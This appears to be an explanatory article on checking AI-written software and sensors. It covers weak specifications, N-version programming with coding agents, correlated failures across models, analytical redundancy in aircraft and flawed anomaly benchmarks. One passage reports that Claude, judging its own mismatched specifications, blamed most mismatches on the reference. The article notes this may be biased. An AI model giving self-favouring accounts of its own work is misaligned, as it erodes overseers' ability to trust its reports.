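As proofs become easier to produce, developers are more tempted to let a model write the specification too. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) warns that if a specification is too weak, the checker may approve an incorrect program. In the number-storing example, if a model left out clause 2, a function that always returns zero would pass because zero is always in range. The guidance system would then receive no useful data.

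A specification can also be empty, meaning that its precondition can never be true, so there are no inputs to check and any program passes. *KaPilot* (2026) describes a test that adds a requirement no program could meet. If the checker still approves the program, the specification is empty. Contradictory assumptions can be hard to spot by reading. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) gives an example from mathematics in which a reviewing step judged a formal statement faithful to the original, even though the formal statement's assumptions contradicted one another.

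These tests do not catch a specification that is meaningful but wrong. If a model reads feet as metres in a written description, then writes both the code and the specification, the two will agree and the proof will succeed. This is a common-cause failure of two checks that look independent. Proofs can also cover the specification but not the code. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study on online banking, nobody proved that the AI-generated code follows the specification.

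Comparing a model's specification with a trusted one helps only if the trusted one is correct. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 98 specifications written by Claude that did not match a benchmark's reference versions. Claude attributed 66 of the mismatches to errors in the reference and only nine to its own errors. Claude was judging its own work, so these counts may be biased in its favor, but the audit as a whole also found many faults in the benchmark.

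The safest arrangement is for people who understand the physical system to write the main specification, or at least to read all of it. That can be a lot of reading, as the tasks in Yang and colleagues' test contain an average of 496 lines of specification, compared with 50 lines of proof. Spiwack recommends keeping the most important statements apart from the proofs, so that any change to them stands out. Engineers can also run a specification on examples with known answers, as *Verus-SpecGym* does, and give the checker deliberately broken programs. If the checker accepts one of them, the specification is too weak.

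## Redundant programs written by AI

Most safety-critical programs have no machine-checked proof of correctness, so they may contain mistakes that testing has not found. One defence, called N-version programming, is to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions at once and use the answer that most of them give. It has mostly been limited to a few specialised systems because hiring a team for each version is expensive. AI can now write extra versions cheaply, but they help only if they fail on different inputs.

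### How programs vote

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming in 1978 as the software counterpart of backup hardware. Several teams write programs from the same specification without communicating with each other. In operation, every version receives the same inputs, and a voter compares the outputs.

Two versions can be enough if the system can go to a safe state when they disagree. In the 1980s, Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If the programs disagreed for long enough, the system disconnected itself and the crew used backup procedures to land. A system that has to keep working needs at least three versions.

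Some supporters hoped that voting would let developers test each version less, and one suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. That hope depended on the versions failing independently, as the voting formula assumes.

### The Knight-Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. To decide, it checks 15 conditions, many of them geometric, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size.

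Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program that had been through several million tests. They checked 241 results for every input and counted a failure if any was wrong.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But the programs tended to fail on the same inputs, with as many as eight failing at once. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if the failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post by the software researcher Derek Jones.

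Voting still helped a good deal. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from the same data that a single program failed 698 times in a million on average, while a group of three failed 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed only about 1.5 times in a million, so its actual failure rate was roughly 25 times higher.

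### The dispute over the result

Avižienis and his former students objected that the experiment had tested casual student programming, not proper N-version programming. They thought that 200 tests were too few and that the problem, specified in six pages, was too small for the versions to differ much. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), they used stricter rules and a 64-page specification. Among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical.

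In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the 200 tests were only an entry check, since the students had already tested their own programs. The students' programs also failed less often than the programs for which UCLA had published failure rates. The longer specification was long partly because it told programmers which algorithms to use, which gives the versions less room to differ.

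They also pointed out that counting identical faults isn't enough, because two programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. The UCLA researchers hadn't published how often that happened. NASA's Langley Research Center later led a similar study of 20 programs, with one of the critics on the team, and it also found that the programs did not fail independently.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that the versions of their program did not fail independently, and the criticisms don't undermine that. Good practice may still reduce shared failures. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment by Cai and colleagues in which better training, a stable specification and cleaner procedures led to far fewer of them.

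### Why separately written programs fail together

The students had not copied one another, because all the shared failures involved programs from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart. One programmer with more than ten years of professional experience made faults that coincided with those of a student with no professional experience. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already explained mathematically that this kind of result occurs because some inputs are harder than others.

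Let θ(x) be the probability that a version fails on input x, if the version is picked at random from all those that programmers might write. The overall failure probability of a random version is the average of θ(x) over all the inputs, written E[θ]. Now pick two versions separately. On any one input x, the two choices are independent, so both versions fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over the inputs gives E[θ²]. The variance of θ is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

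P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the value expected if the programs fail independently. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So whenever some inputs are harder than others, separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers never communicate.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.5, and the rest never cause a failure. A randomly chosen version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If versions failed independently, two of them would fail together with probability 0.005², or 0.000025. But they can fail only on the hard inputs, where each has a 0.5 chance of failing, so the actual probability is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, which is 100 times as high.

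The table shows four ways to get the same average failure probability of 0.005. The last column applies the two-out-of-three voting formula to each input separately.

| Which inputs are hard | Both of two versions fail | A vote of three fails |
|---|---|---|
| All equally (θ = 0.005) | 0.000025 | 0.000075 |
| 5% of inputs (θ = 0.1) | 0.0005 | 0.0014 |
| 1% of inputs (θ = 0.5) | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 0.5% of inputs (θ = 1) | 0.005 | 0.005 |

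In the last two rows, the vote is no better than a single version. If θ were 0.6 on the hard inputs, the vote would be worse than a single version.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions that come from different processes, for example different languages or algorithms. This is known as forced diversity. If θ_A and θ_B describe the difficulty of each input for the two processes, then

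P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard for both processes, but it can also be negative. Suppose each process has trouble with 1% of inputs, again with θ = 0.5, and no input is hard for both. The two versions then never fail together, which is better than independence predicts. But if more than 1% of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the pair does worse than independence predicts.

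For AI, this means that the number of models or languages matters less than whether they find different inputs hard.

### Repeating the experiment with AI agents

*Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar et al., 2024), an early AI tool for N-version programming, had the narrower aim of protecting against compiler bugs. It used a language model to rewrite existing functions in different ways, then a formal checker to keep only the rewrites that behaved exactly like the original. From 30 functions, it produced 234 proven equivalents, of which 126 were still different after compilation. Running several of them together gave protection because a compiler bug may affect one rewrite and not another. It could not protect against a mistake in the original function, because a rewrite without that mistake would fail the check.

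In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the Knight-Leveson experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original missile specification to coding agents, which are language models equipped to write, run and correct code. They used 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, through five agent systems. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, making 69 configurations.

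As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 tests to enter the main experiment, and 48 did. Of the 21 attempts that Ron and colleagues excluded, 12 never produced the required program, five produced one that crashed immediately and four produced one that gave wrong answers.

On the million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs made no mistakes. But two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if they failed independently. Changing the language or the agent system did not prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

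The comparison with the 115.36 coincident failures expected under independence makes the programs look more independent than they were, because one very unreliable program inflates the expected number. That program failed 10,469 times, and the published totals imply that it accounts for roughly 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Without it, independence would predict about 30, but the remaining programs still failed together on at least 419 inputs. That is about 14 times the prediction, compared with ten times for the students' programs. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because they also depend on how reliable the individual programs are, but they give no sign that the AI programs were more independent than the students'.

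### A shared mistake about circles

Most of the shared failures came from one geometric error. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. This requires finding the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many of the AI programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three and can be much larger.

The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost in a line. A circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains all of them, while the circle that passes through all three has its centre at (5, −12) and a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that mistakenly uses the second circle reports that they don't.

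Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. That fits some errors, such as those in two conditions about angles, where two mathematically equivalent formulas give different answers once the program allows for rounding. The circle error looks more like an ordinary misunderstanding of geometry, which a clearer specification might not have prevented. A 1990 analysis of the students' programs also traced many of their shared failures to particular geometric calculations.

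The published totals imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ was about 18/48, or 0.375, on those inputs and close to zero almost everywhere else. With θ at 0.375, the voting formula predicts that a group of three will fail on about 133 of the 419 inputs. The actual average was 131.

### How much voting helped

Ron and colleagues then simulated every possible group of three programs, with two-out-of-three voting:

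| Failures in a million inputs | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 48 | 17,296 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Average | 387.44 | 130.99 |
| Worst | 10,469 | 419 |

They regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The average number of failures did fall by two-thirds, but a single program with 10,469 failures contributes 218 (10,469/48) of the single-program average of 387. Almost any two other programs can outvote it, which explains more than four-fifths of the improvement. Without that program, the single-program average would be 173, and voting would lower it only to between 120 and 140.

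So voting was very effective against mistakes that only one program made, but did little about the mistake that many programs shared. The worst groups still failed 419 times because at least two of their three programs had the circle error. The threefold improvement is much smaller than the 19-fold improvement for the students' programs, even though the AI programs were individually more reliable.

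Choosing a good agent might have worked better than voting. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed. But this was a single experiment with one program per configuration, so a different agent could do best in another run. The specification has also been public for decades, so some models may have seen solutions or discussions of it in training.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

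*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded the 41% of solutions that failed any of three basic tests, then looked for shared failures among the rest. On ordinary inputs, an average of 66% of pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. The average rose to 72% on inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted number.

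The study also measured how much correlated failures reduced the benefit of voting. A solution counted as reliable if it passed every test, and the average reliability of a single solution was 0.88. Voting raised it to 0.90 with three solutions and 0.91 with five. These gains were only 43% and 44% of what they would have been if the solutions had failed independently, which implies that five independent solutions would have reached roughly 0.95.

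Mixing models helped the most. When all the solutions came from the same model, voting achieved only 27% of the possible gain with three solutions and 24% with five. Mixing languages helped less, and changing the prompt made hardly any difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. Five versions from one model therefore give much less protection than one would expect from five programs.

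But the best mixture of models was no more reliable than the best model alone. GPT-OSS had a reliability of 0.98 by itself, while voting among solutions from GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest pair, reached 0.97. Weaker versions added to the vote can outvote a correct one.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. In one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's values were arranged. Programs that fail on different tests can therefore share a weakness, and may be less diverse than they appear.

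None of the twelve models in the study was among the strongest available in 2026. The stronger ones were less likely to fail on the same inputs as other models, but repeated solutions from the same strong model still tended to fail together. Contest problems are also unusually clear and self-contained, and versions may share more misunderstandings when the specification is long and ambiguous.

### Pairing a human program with an AI program

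If models resemble one another because they learned from similar code, it might be better to pair an AI-written program with one written by a person. Almeida and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on three contest problems, using thousands of programs that people had submitted years before language models were common and thousands more from 14 models.

The study counted a pair of programs as failing only when both failed. This suits a system in which either program can trigger a safe action, such as an emergency shutdown. The measure is more lenient than voting because one correct program is enough.

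To imitate better programmers, Almeida and colleagues removed the worst programs from each group until the average failure probability fell to a chosen level. They then calculated how many times more reliable a pair was than a single program. The last column below gives the ratio expected if the two programs failed independently, which is one divided by the failure probability.

| Problem | Average failure probability | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If independent |
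|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

The mixed pair did best in both rows. On the 3n+1 problem, it came close to what independence predicts, and in some groups of programs it did better than that, which requires the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had described. On the Factovisors problem, the mixed pair was almost twice as good as a human pair but about 250 times worse than independence predicts.

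The 3n+1 results show how programs can share a mistake. Each program receives two whole numbers and has to analyse every number between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, programs written by people failed about 43% of the time, and those written by commercial models about 2.5%. The first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 tests, so many people probably assumed that the smaller number would come first. Programs written by the smaller, freely available models tended to fail on the same tests as the human programs. Pairing a human program with one of these would do little to protect against this mistake, whereas pairing it with a commercial model's program would usually catch it.

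Very large improvement figures can be misleading. One combination of human programs and smaller models appeared to improve reliability by a factor of 2.9 million, but Almeida and colleagues call the figure deceptive because nearly all of that reliability came from the human program. At very low failure probabilities, most programs in the groups are perfect, and the result can depend on one remaining type of fault. The models may also have done better than they would on new work, because solutions to the programming problems have been online for years.

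### Where cheap versions help

Extra versions may be more useful for finding faults before a system enters service than for outvoting them afterwards. Engineers can run several versions on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement, without working out the right answers in advance. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, about 13,200 of the groups of three contained at least one program with the circle error. In 94% of those groups, at least one other program would have given the right answer, so comparing their answers would have exposed the mistake. Voting would have produced the wrong answer in 41% of those groups. Engineers could then correct the mistake in every version once a comparison had exposed it.

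A comparison can reveal a fault only if it includes an input that triggers it. Here, only 419 inputs in a million did, so finding the first disagreement would take about 2,400 random tests on average. The 200 entry tests had an 8% chance of including such an input. Unlike a vote in flight, a comparison during development can run for weeks. Disagreements can also reveal ambiguities in the specification, and Ron and colleagues suggest using AI-written versions to find and clarify them.

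Running extra versions in operation makes most sense when the system can switch to a safe state if they disagree, as with the Gothenburg signals. Two versions then cause harm only if they are wrong in the same way at the same time. However, the system stops whenever either version makes a mistake that the other doesn't. Where the system has to keep running, a developer should first find out whether the best single program does just as well. Extra versions also need computing power, maintenance and a working voter, even if the code was cheap to write.

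### Why an average gain does not prove very high reliability

In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the 17,296 groups of three programs failed an average of 131 times each. About two-thirds of the groups never failed, and nearly all the rest failed about 419 times. An aircraft would carry only one group, so the average is a poor guide to how reliable its programs would be.

A million successful tests also don't show that a group of programs is safe enough. By the 3/n rule, they give 95% confidence only that the group fails on fewer than three inputs in a million. If a flight-control computer handles ten inputs a second, and each is a separate chance to fail, the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures works out to about three in 100 trillion inputs, which is about 100 million times lower than the bound from the tests.

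Engineers can't assume that the benefit of voting will continue as the programs improve. Littlewood and colleagues found opposite trends in two experiments. When they removed the 15 least reliable programs from the Knight-Leveson data, the average benefit of voting rose from 19-fold to 92-fold. But in the NASA experiment, which simulated several conditions, the benefit was twofold where the programs were most reliable and 64-fold in a condition where they failed much more often. The researchers concluded that developers may be unable to tell in advance which trend applies to their own system.

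Engineers can't assume independence either. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify that assumption at such low failure rates. In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson advised against relying on N-version programming for extremely high reliability, though not against using it at all. They also noted that most experiments had not compared it with spending the same money on better testing or formal verification.

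AI has lowered the cost of both writing the programs and running such experiments. In June 2026, the software engineer Martyn Thomas commented on another project, in which AI wrote five versions of a long specification. He warned that different language models may share weaknesses, just as people with similar training do. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, Thomas (2026) hopes to see more research before anyone claims that the technique is adequate for safety applications. Useful experiments would give the strongest current models new specifications that are not online, and would include mistakes in the specifications, like the shutdown rule on Ariane 5.

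## Detecting faults and replacing failed sensors with models

Correct software can still do harm if a broken sensor gives it a wrong number, and ice, dirt or a bird can disable several identical sensors at once. Analytical redundancy uses a model and other measurements to compute a value that can check or replace a sensor's reading. Those measurements can come from a different kind of instrument in a different place, so the computed value may remain usable when the sensors fail. Aircraft engineers have studied such estimates since the 1950s, mostly with models based on physics. Machine learning lets them build the model from past data instead, which helps when the physics is hard to express in equations.

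### How a model checks an airspeed sensor

An airliner measures its airspeed with pitot tubes, which point forwards and measure the pressure of the oncoming air. A computer can also work out the speed without them. The wings have to support the aircraft's weight, and their lift depends on the speed and on the angle of attack, the angle at which they meet the air. So if the computer knows the weight and the angle, it can calculate the speed:

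V = √( 2nmg / [ρS(C₀ + C₁α)] )

Here m is the aircraft's mass, g is gravity, ρ is the density of air at sea level (which airspeed indicators use by convention), S is the wing area and α is the angle of attack. The load factor n is 1 in level flight and higher in a turn. C₀ and C₁, which engineers measure in advance, describe how much lift the wing produces. For a 200-tonne aircraft in level flight with 440 square metres of wing, C₀ = 0.2, C₁ = 0.1 per degree and α = 3 degrees, the formula gives 121 metres per second, or 235 knots. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes a backup speed that is computed from the same quantities and is accurate to within 15 knots.

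A monitoring system uses such an estimate as follows:

1. The model predicts the airspeed from other measurements, say 235 knots.
2. The computer subtracts the prediction from the pitot reading. The difference is the residual, r = y − ŷ. If the pitot tube reads 195 knots, the residual is −40.
3. If the residual is larger than a threshold in either direction, the computer reports a fault.
4. The computer works out which part has failed. One residual can't settle this, because the pitot tube, the angle-of-attack sensor or the weight figure could be wrong.
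5. The computer stops using the faulty reading, and the prediction may take its place.

*Advanced Fault Detection and Diagnosis Exploiting Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, explains that engineers choose the threshold according to how many false alarms they will accept. Suppose random noise gives the residual a standard deviation of 5 knots, and the computer makes one independent check every second.

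| Threshold | False alarms | Average time to notice a 10-knot error |
|---|---|---|
| 15 knots | 10 an hour | 6 seconds |
| 20 knots | One every 4.4 hours | 44 seconds |
| 25 knots | One every 480 hours | 12 minutes |

Averaging the readings improves this trade-off. The average of 25 readings has a standard deviation of 1 knot, so a threshold of 5 knots would catch a 10-knot error in about 25 seconds and produce a false alarm only once in 12,000 hours. But averaging removes only random noise. If the computer has the weight wrong by 5%, its prediction will always be off by about 6 knots, and the threshold has to allow for that.

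*A review of fault types and analytical and hardware redundancy* (Domajnko, 2024) distinguishes a bias, which appears suddenly and stays constant, from a drift, which grows gradually and is hard to notice at first. A learned model can make drift even harder to notice if engineers keep retraining it on recent data, because it may come to treat the drifting readings as normal.

### Why most alarms can be false

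Serious faults are rare, so even a very accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours. The monitor detects 99% of faults, and it raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the hours without one. Over 10,000 hours it will produce 0.99 real alarms on average and about ten false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

0.99 / (0.99 + 10) ≈ 9%

A second check with the same accuracy changes this dramatically if the two are independent and the system raises an alarm only when both agree:

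| Arrangement | Faults detected | False alarms in 10,000 hours | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 99% | 10 | 9% |
| Two checks, either can raise the alarm | 99.99% | 20 | 5% |
| Two checks, both must agree | 98% | 0.01 | 99% |
| The same, but a tenth of each check's false alarms have a shared cause | 98% | 1 | 49% |

The last row applies the beta-factor model again, this time to false alarms. For example, two airspeed checks might both give false alarms because they use the same wrong weight figure.

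Whether 9% is good enough depends on what people do about an alarm. If a mechanic spends ten minutes checking a pump, eleven visits for each real fault may be worthwhile. If the alarm shuts down a reactor, ten unnecessary shutdowns for each real fault would be far too many. A plant with 1,000 such monitors would have a false alarm about once an hour, and its operators might start to ignore the alarms.

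The 2026 review mentions methods that detect mechanical faults with over 99% accuracy after training on few labelled examples. To judge whether an alarm is likely to be correct, an operator would also need to know the false-alarm rate and how often real faults occur.

### Tracing a fault to one sensor

In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) demonstrated the whole process at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Their diagnosis program, PRO-AID, uses equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy that should balance when everything works. They tried it on a loop of pipes carrying liquid sodium, a coolant in some reactor designs.

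The operators added 10 °C to the reading of a thermocouple at the outlet of a heat exchanger. About a minute later, once it could rule out random noise, PRO-AID detected that five of its equations no longer balanced.

All five equations use the altered thermocouple. Each of the three other thermocouples involved is missing from at least one of the five, so an error in any one of them could not explain all five imbalances. A flow meter also appears in all five, so the program must also consider the equations that still balanced. It compares the full pattern of balanced and unbalanced equations with the pattern each possible fault would produce, and only a fault in the altered thermocouple matched.

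A language model, GPT-4, then explained the diagnosis in plain English and answered questions about it. It did not find the fault itself, and the system limited it to information from PRO-AID and the sensors. Its explanations were still uneven. Asked about a healthy thermocouple, it described the readings as becoming less consistent, then correctly concluded that the sensor was working normally. An operator would have had trouble following that reasoning.

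Dave and colleagues reported only one error, a sudden one that the operators had introduced on purpose. They did not give a false-alarm rate, and a sudden 10-degree jump is much easier to detect than a drift of one degree a year in a working reactor's thermocouple. According to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, the engineers claimed that the demonstration showed the system can be trusted in complex systems, which goes beyond what the experiment tested.

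*Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) reports that another nuclear diagnosis tool answered 60 questions with high accuracy. The test measures how well the tool interprets and answers questions, and a tool could score well on it but still miss real faults.

### Five airspeeds on a damaged A350

Much better field evidence comes from an Air France Airbus A350 that left Osaka for Paris on 28 May 2023 with 323 people on board. A bird had earlier damaged the radome, the nose cone that covers the weather radar. During the flight the radome caved in and disturbed the air flowing over the speed probes behind it. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, reconstructed what followed in *Incident to the AIRBUS A350-900 registered F-HTYO operated by Air France* (2025).

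The A350 has five sources of airspeed. Three are the main systems, and the fourth is a standby system with its own probes. The fifth is a backup speed that the computers calculate without pitot tubes, using either the angle of attack and weight or pressure sensors in the engines. The computers compare each source with a reference value calculated from the currently accepted sources, reject any source that differs too much, and accept it again if it recovers. During this flight, they changed the source on the captain's display 13 times and never lost more than three of the five sources at once.

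The monitoring did not catch every false speed reading immediately. When the flaps extended before landing, the speeds on the two pilots' displays fell by about 30 and 20 knots within seconds. The autopilot and automatic throttle were following one of these false readings, so they lowered the nose and added thrust. The computers rejected the captain's source after about 20 seconds, but the co-pilot's only about three minutes later, after the flap setting changed again. By then the crew had switched to the backup speed and were flying by hand, and they landed safely.

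The crew left the three main systems on, so the aircraft displayed the engine-based backup speed, which is reliable only if the engines turn at 40% or more of their reference speed. The procedure required them to switch the main systems off so that the computers could select the better calculation method. Aviation Week's *Bird Strike Damage Led To Air France A350 Airspeed Incident, BEA Says* reports that investigators did not think this lapse had compromised safety.

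Neither Airbus nor the BEA mentions machine learning in this system, so the flight is good evidence for analytical redundancy but not for learned models.

### Physics-based, learned and combined models

A physics-based model has few adjustable numbers, and an engineer can check each of them. It can also work in conditions that nobody has recorded, if its equations include what has changed. However, the 2026 review notes that accurate models of complicated plants are expensive to build, and that a residual may come from an error in the model instead of a fault in the plant.

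A learned model can use signals that are very hard to describe with equations. Smith, Swift and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Flow Velocity and Vehicle Angle-of-Attack from Non-invasive Piezoelectric Structural Measurements*, put vibration sensors on the inside of a vehicle's skin and trained a neural network to estimate airspeed from the vibrations. In a wind tunnel, the average error was under 2.27 metres per second, or 0.21%. The sensors are out of the airflow, so ice can't block them. But the network was trained and tested on the same 16 wind-tunnel runs, with a stretch from the middle of each held back for testing. This shows that the network can fill a gap in a run it was partly trained on, but entirely new runs would be a harder test, and flight would be harder still.

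*Airspeed estimation for UAVs using only propeller feedback* (2025) describes a simpler method for small drones that estimates airspeed from the propeller's power and rotation speed, without a model of how the whole drone flies.

Combined models take most of their estimate from physics equations. For example, the lift formula might predict an airspeed of 235 knots, and a neural network trained on past flights might add a correction. If engineers limit the correction to 10 knots, the estimate stays within 10 knots of the formula's prediction even when the network's output is nonsense. Engineers can also use fixed rules to detect major faults and machine learning to detect subtle ones, and the 2026 review describes a spacecraft power system that does this.

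*Hybrid Air Data System Architecture* (Rovelli, Brandl and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of modelling the probes on a training aircraft, using data from about 120 earlier test flights. One model used every available variable, and the other used only those known to be physically relevant. The first predicted the angle-of-attack probe better, while the second predicted the pressure probes better.

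### When the estimate fails along with the sensor

Any model can go wrong in conditions it doesn't cover. Extending the flaps makes a wing produce more lift at the same angle. If this raises C₀ in the earlier example from 0.2 to 0.5, but the model still uses 0.2, then at an angle of 3 degrees the model estimates 235 knots when the aircraft is flying at 185. Overestimating the speed is dangerous because the aircraft could be close to stalling.

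Rovelli and colleagues ran into this problem with a formula for estimating the angle of attack. The flap-position signal did not meet the required safety level, so their system couldn't rely on it to adjust the formula. Instead, the system stops using the estimate when the flaps are out. In 2023 test flights, the estimate otherwise agreed well with a precise reference probe.

In that case the engineers knew exactly which conditions their formula left out. This is harder to know for a neural network, which will usually produce a plausible number for any input. A program can warn when inputs fall outside the range of the training data, but they may stay within that range when something else has changed. For instance, training flights would not normally include an A350 with a collapsed nose.

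Sensors often fail because conditions are unusual, so a learned substitute is most likely to be needed when it is least reliable. Suppose a model that replaces an aircraft's pitot tubes gives a wrong airspeed 1% of the time in ordinary weather and 30% of the time in severe icing, which makes up 1% of flying. Its error rate across typical flights would be only about 1.3%. But if 90% of pitot failures happen in severe icing, the model will be wrong about 27% of the time when the aircraft needs it. Severe icing is difficult for both the sensor and the model, just as some inputs are difficult enough to make separately written programs fail together.

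The substitute may also depend on another sensor that can fail, or even on the sensor it is supposed to replace. Rovelli and colleagues' formula for the angle of attack uses pressure readings from the pitot tubes. If the tubes freeze, the estimate will be wrong, and the system may reject a healthy angle-of-attack probe. *Hybrid Model-Based and Data-Driven Wind Velocity Estimator for an Autonomous Robotic Airship* (2019) calculates several of its neural network's inputs from the pitot reading. That is reasonable for estimating wind, the paper's goal, but such a network could not replace a failed pitot tube. The paper's simulated flights were also all at an airspeed of 7 metres per second and a height of 50 metres.

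Shared inputs caused a false alert on the damaged A350. One check on the standby attitude instruments, which show how the aircraft is tilted, used airspeed data, so the crew got a warning about those instruments when the airspeed data went wrong. BEA considered the warning inappropriate, and Airbus was looking into a change. The A350's backup speed may not be fully independent either, because each main system gets its angle of attack and its speed from the same multi-function probe. Airbus' *Safety first #26* (2018) describes ice ridges that form under the nose and can make the main systems read low. The engine sensors could help in this case because they are much farther from the nose.

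Manufacturers can also use a monitor to justify leaving out another protection. European rules normally require a warning when a pitot tube's heater fails, but the A350 doesn't give one if only a single heater fails. In *Airbus A350-941*, the European aviation regulator EASA says that Airbus's proposal for meeting the rule another way relies on the system that compares the airspeeds. This may well be safe, but it makes a missed fault more serious. Replacing a failed sensor with an estimate of its reading has a similar drawback, because the sensor can no longer reveal a mistake in the estimate.

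### Flaws in the standard tests

Researchers usually compare fault detectors on public sets of recorded data in which someone has marked the anomalies, the stretches where something went wrong. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, argue that much of the apparent progress on these tests may be an illusion. They found four problems:

- Many of the anomalies are trivially easy to find.
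- Anomalies are far too common. In some recordings they take up more than half of the test data.
- Some labels are wrong. In one recording, two almost identical drops appear, but only one carries a label.
- Many recordings end in a failure, so a detector can score well by guessing that the last readings are abnormal.

Wu and Keogh tried to solve each test with a single line of code, such as a rule that flags any jump above a certain size, to show how easy the tests are. This worked for 316 of the 367 recordings in a popular set from Yahoo, including 91% of the artificial recordings but only 66% of the real ones. They searched for the best settings for each recording separately, so their one-liners would not make a practical detector. But if such a simple rule can pass a test, passing it is not evidence that a complicated neural network is worth having.

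A widely used NASA dataset contains telemetry, the measurements that spacecraft send back to Earth. The faulty signal changes by orders of magnitude in about half of the examples and freezes in others. Wu and Keogh consider perhaps 10% of the examples even mildly challenging. High scores on this dataset are therefore weak evidence that a detector would notice a subtle fault on a real mission.

Scoring can also inflate the results. Under a common rule called point adjustment, a detector that flags any single moment of an anomaly gets credit for detecting all of it. Suppose a recording of 10,000 readings contains one anomaly that lasts for 1,000. A program that flags 1% of readings at random will almost certainly hit the anomaly at least once, so it gets credit for all 1,000. It will also flag about 90 normal readings. The program is then scored as finding 100% of the anomaly, with about 92%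 of its detections correct.

Newer benchmarks fix some of these problems. Each recording in Wu and Keogh's own collection, the UCR archive, has exactly one anomaly, which the detector must locate. This makes scores easy to interpret, but because every recording contains an anomaly, the test doesn't measure false alarms. TSB-AD, a benchmark from 2024, corrects labels and uses more realistic anomalies. *PaAno* (2026), which presents a new detector, uses TSB-AD without point adjustment and adds four measures that don't require a threshold.

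Recordings that end in failure may be partly realistic. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) points out that machines usually run normally before they fail. Researchers could keep that order and still remove the clue by cutting recordings off at random times.

Tests in real use remain uncommon, even for computer systems, where data is plentiful. Fotia, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) started with 5,800 search results on using AI to keep such systems running and found 42 studies good enough to include in their review, *Artificial Intelligence for High-Availability Systems*. They report that a significant share of the literature still lacked large-scale validation or real-world deployment.

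### Predicting when a part will wear out

A monitor can also estimate how long a part will last before it fails, which engineers call its remaining useful life. Suppose a bearing vibrates at 4 millimetres per second, the vibration grows by 0.01 every hour, and the bearing is unsafe above 7. At that rate it has 300 hours left. Wear is rarely this steady, so a learned model uses the histories of similar bearings to predict how the vibration will grow.

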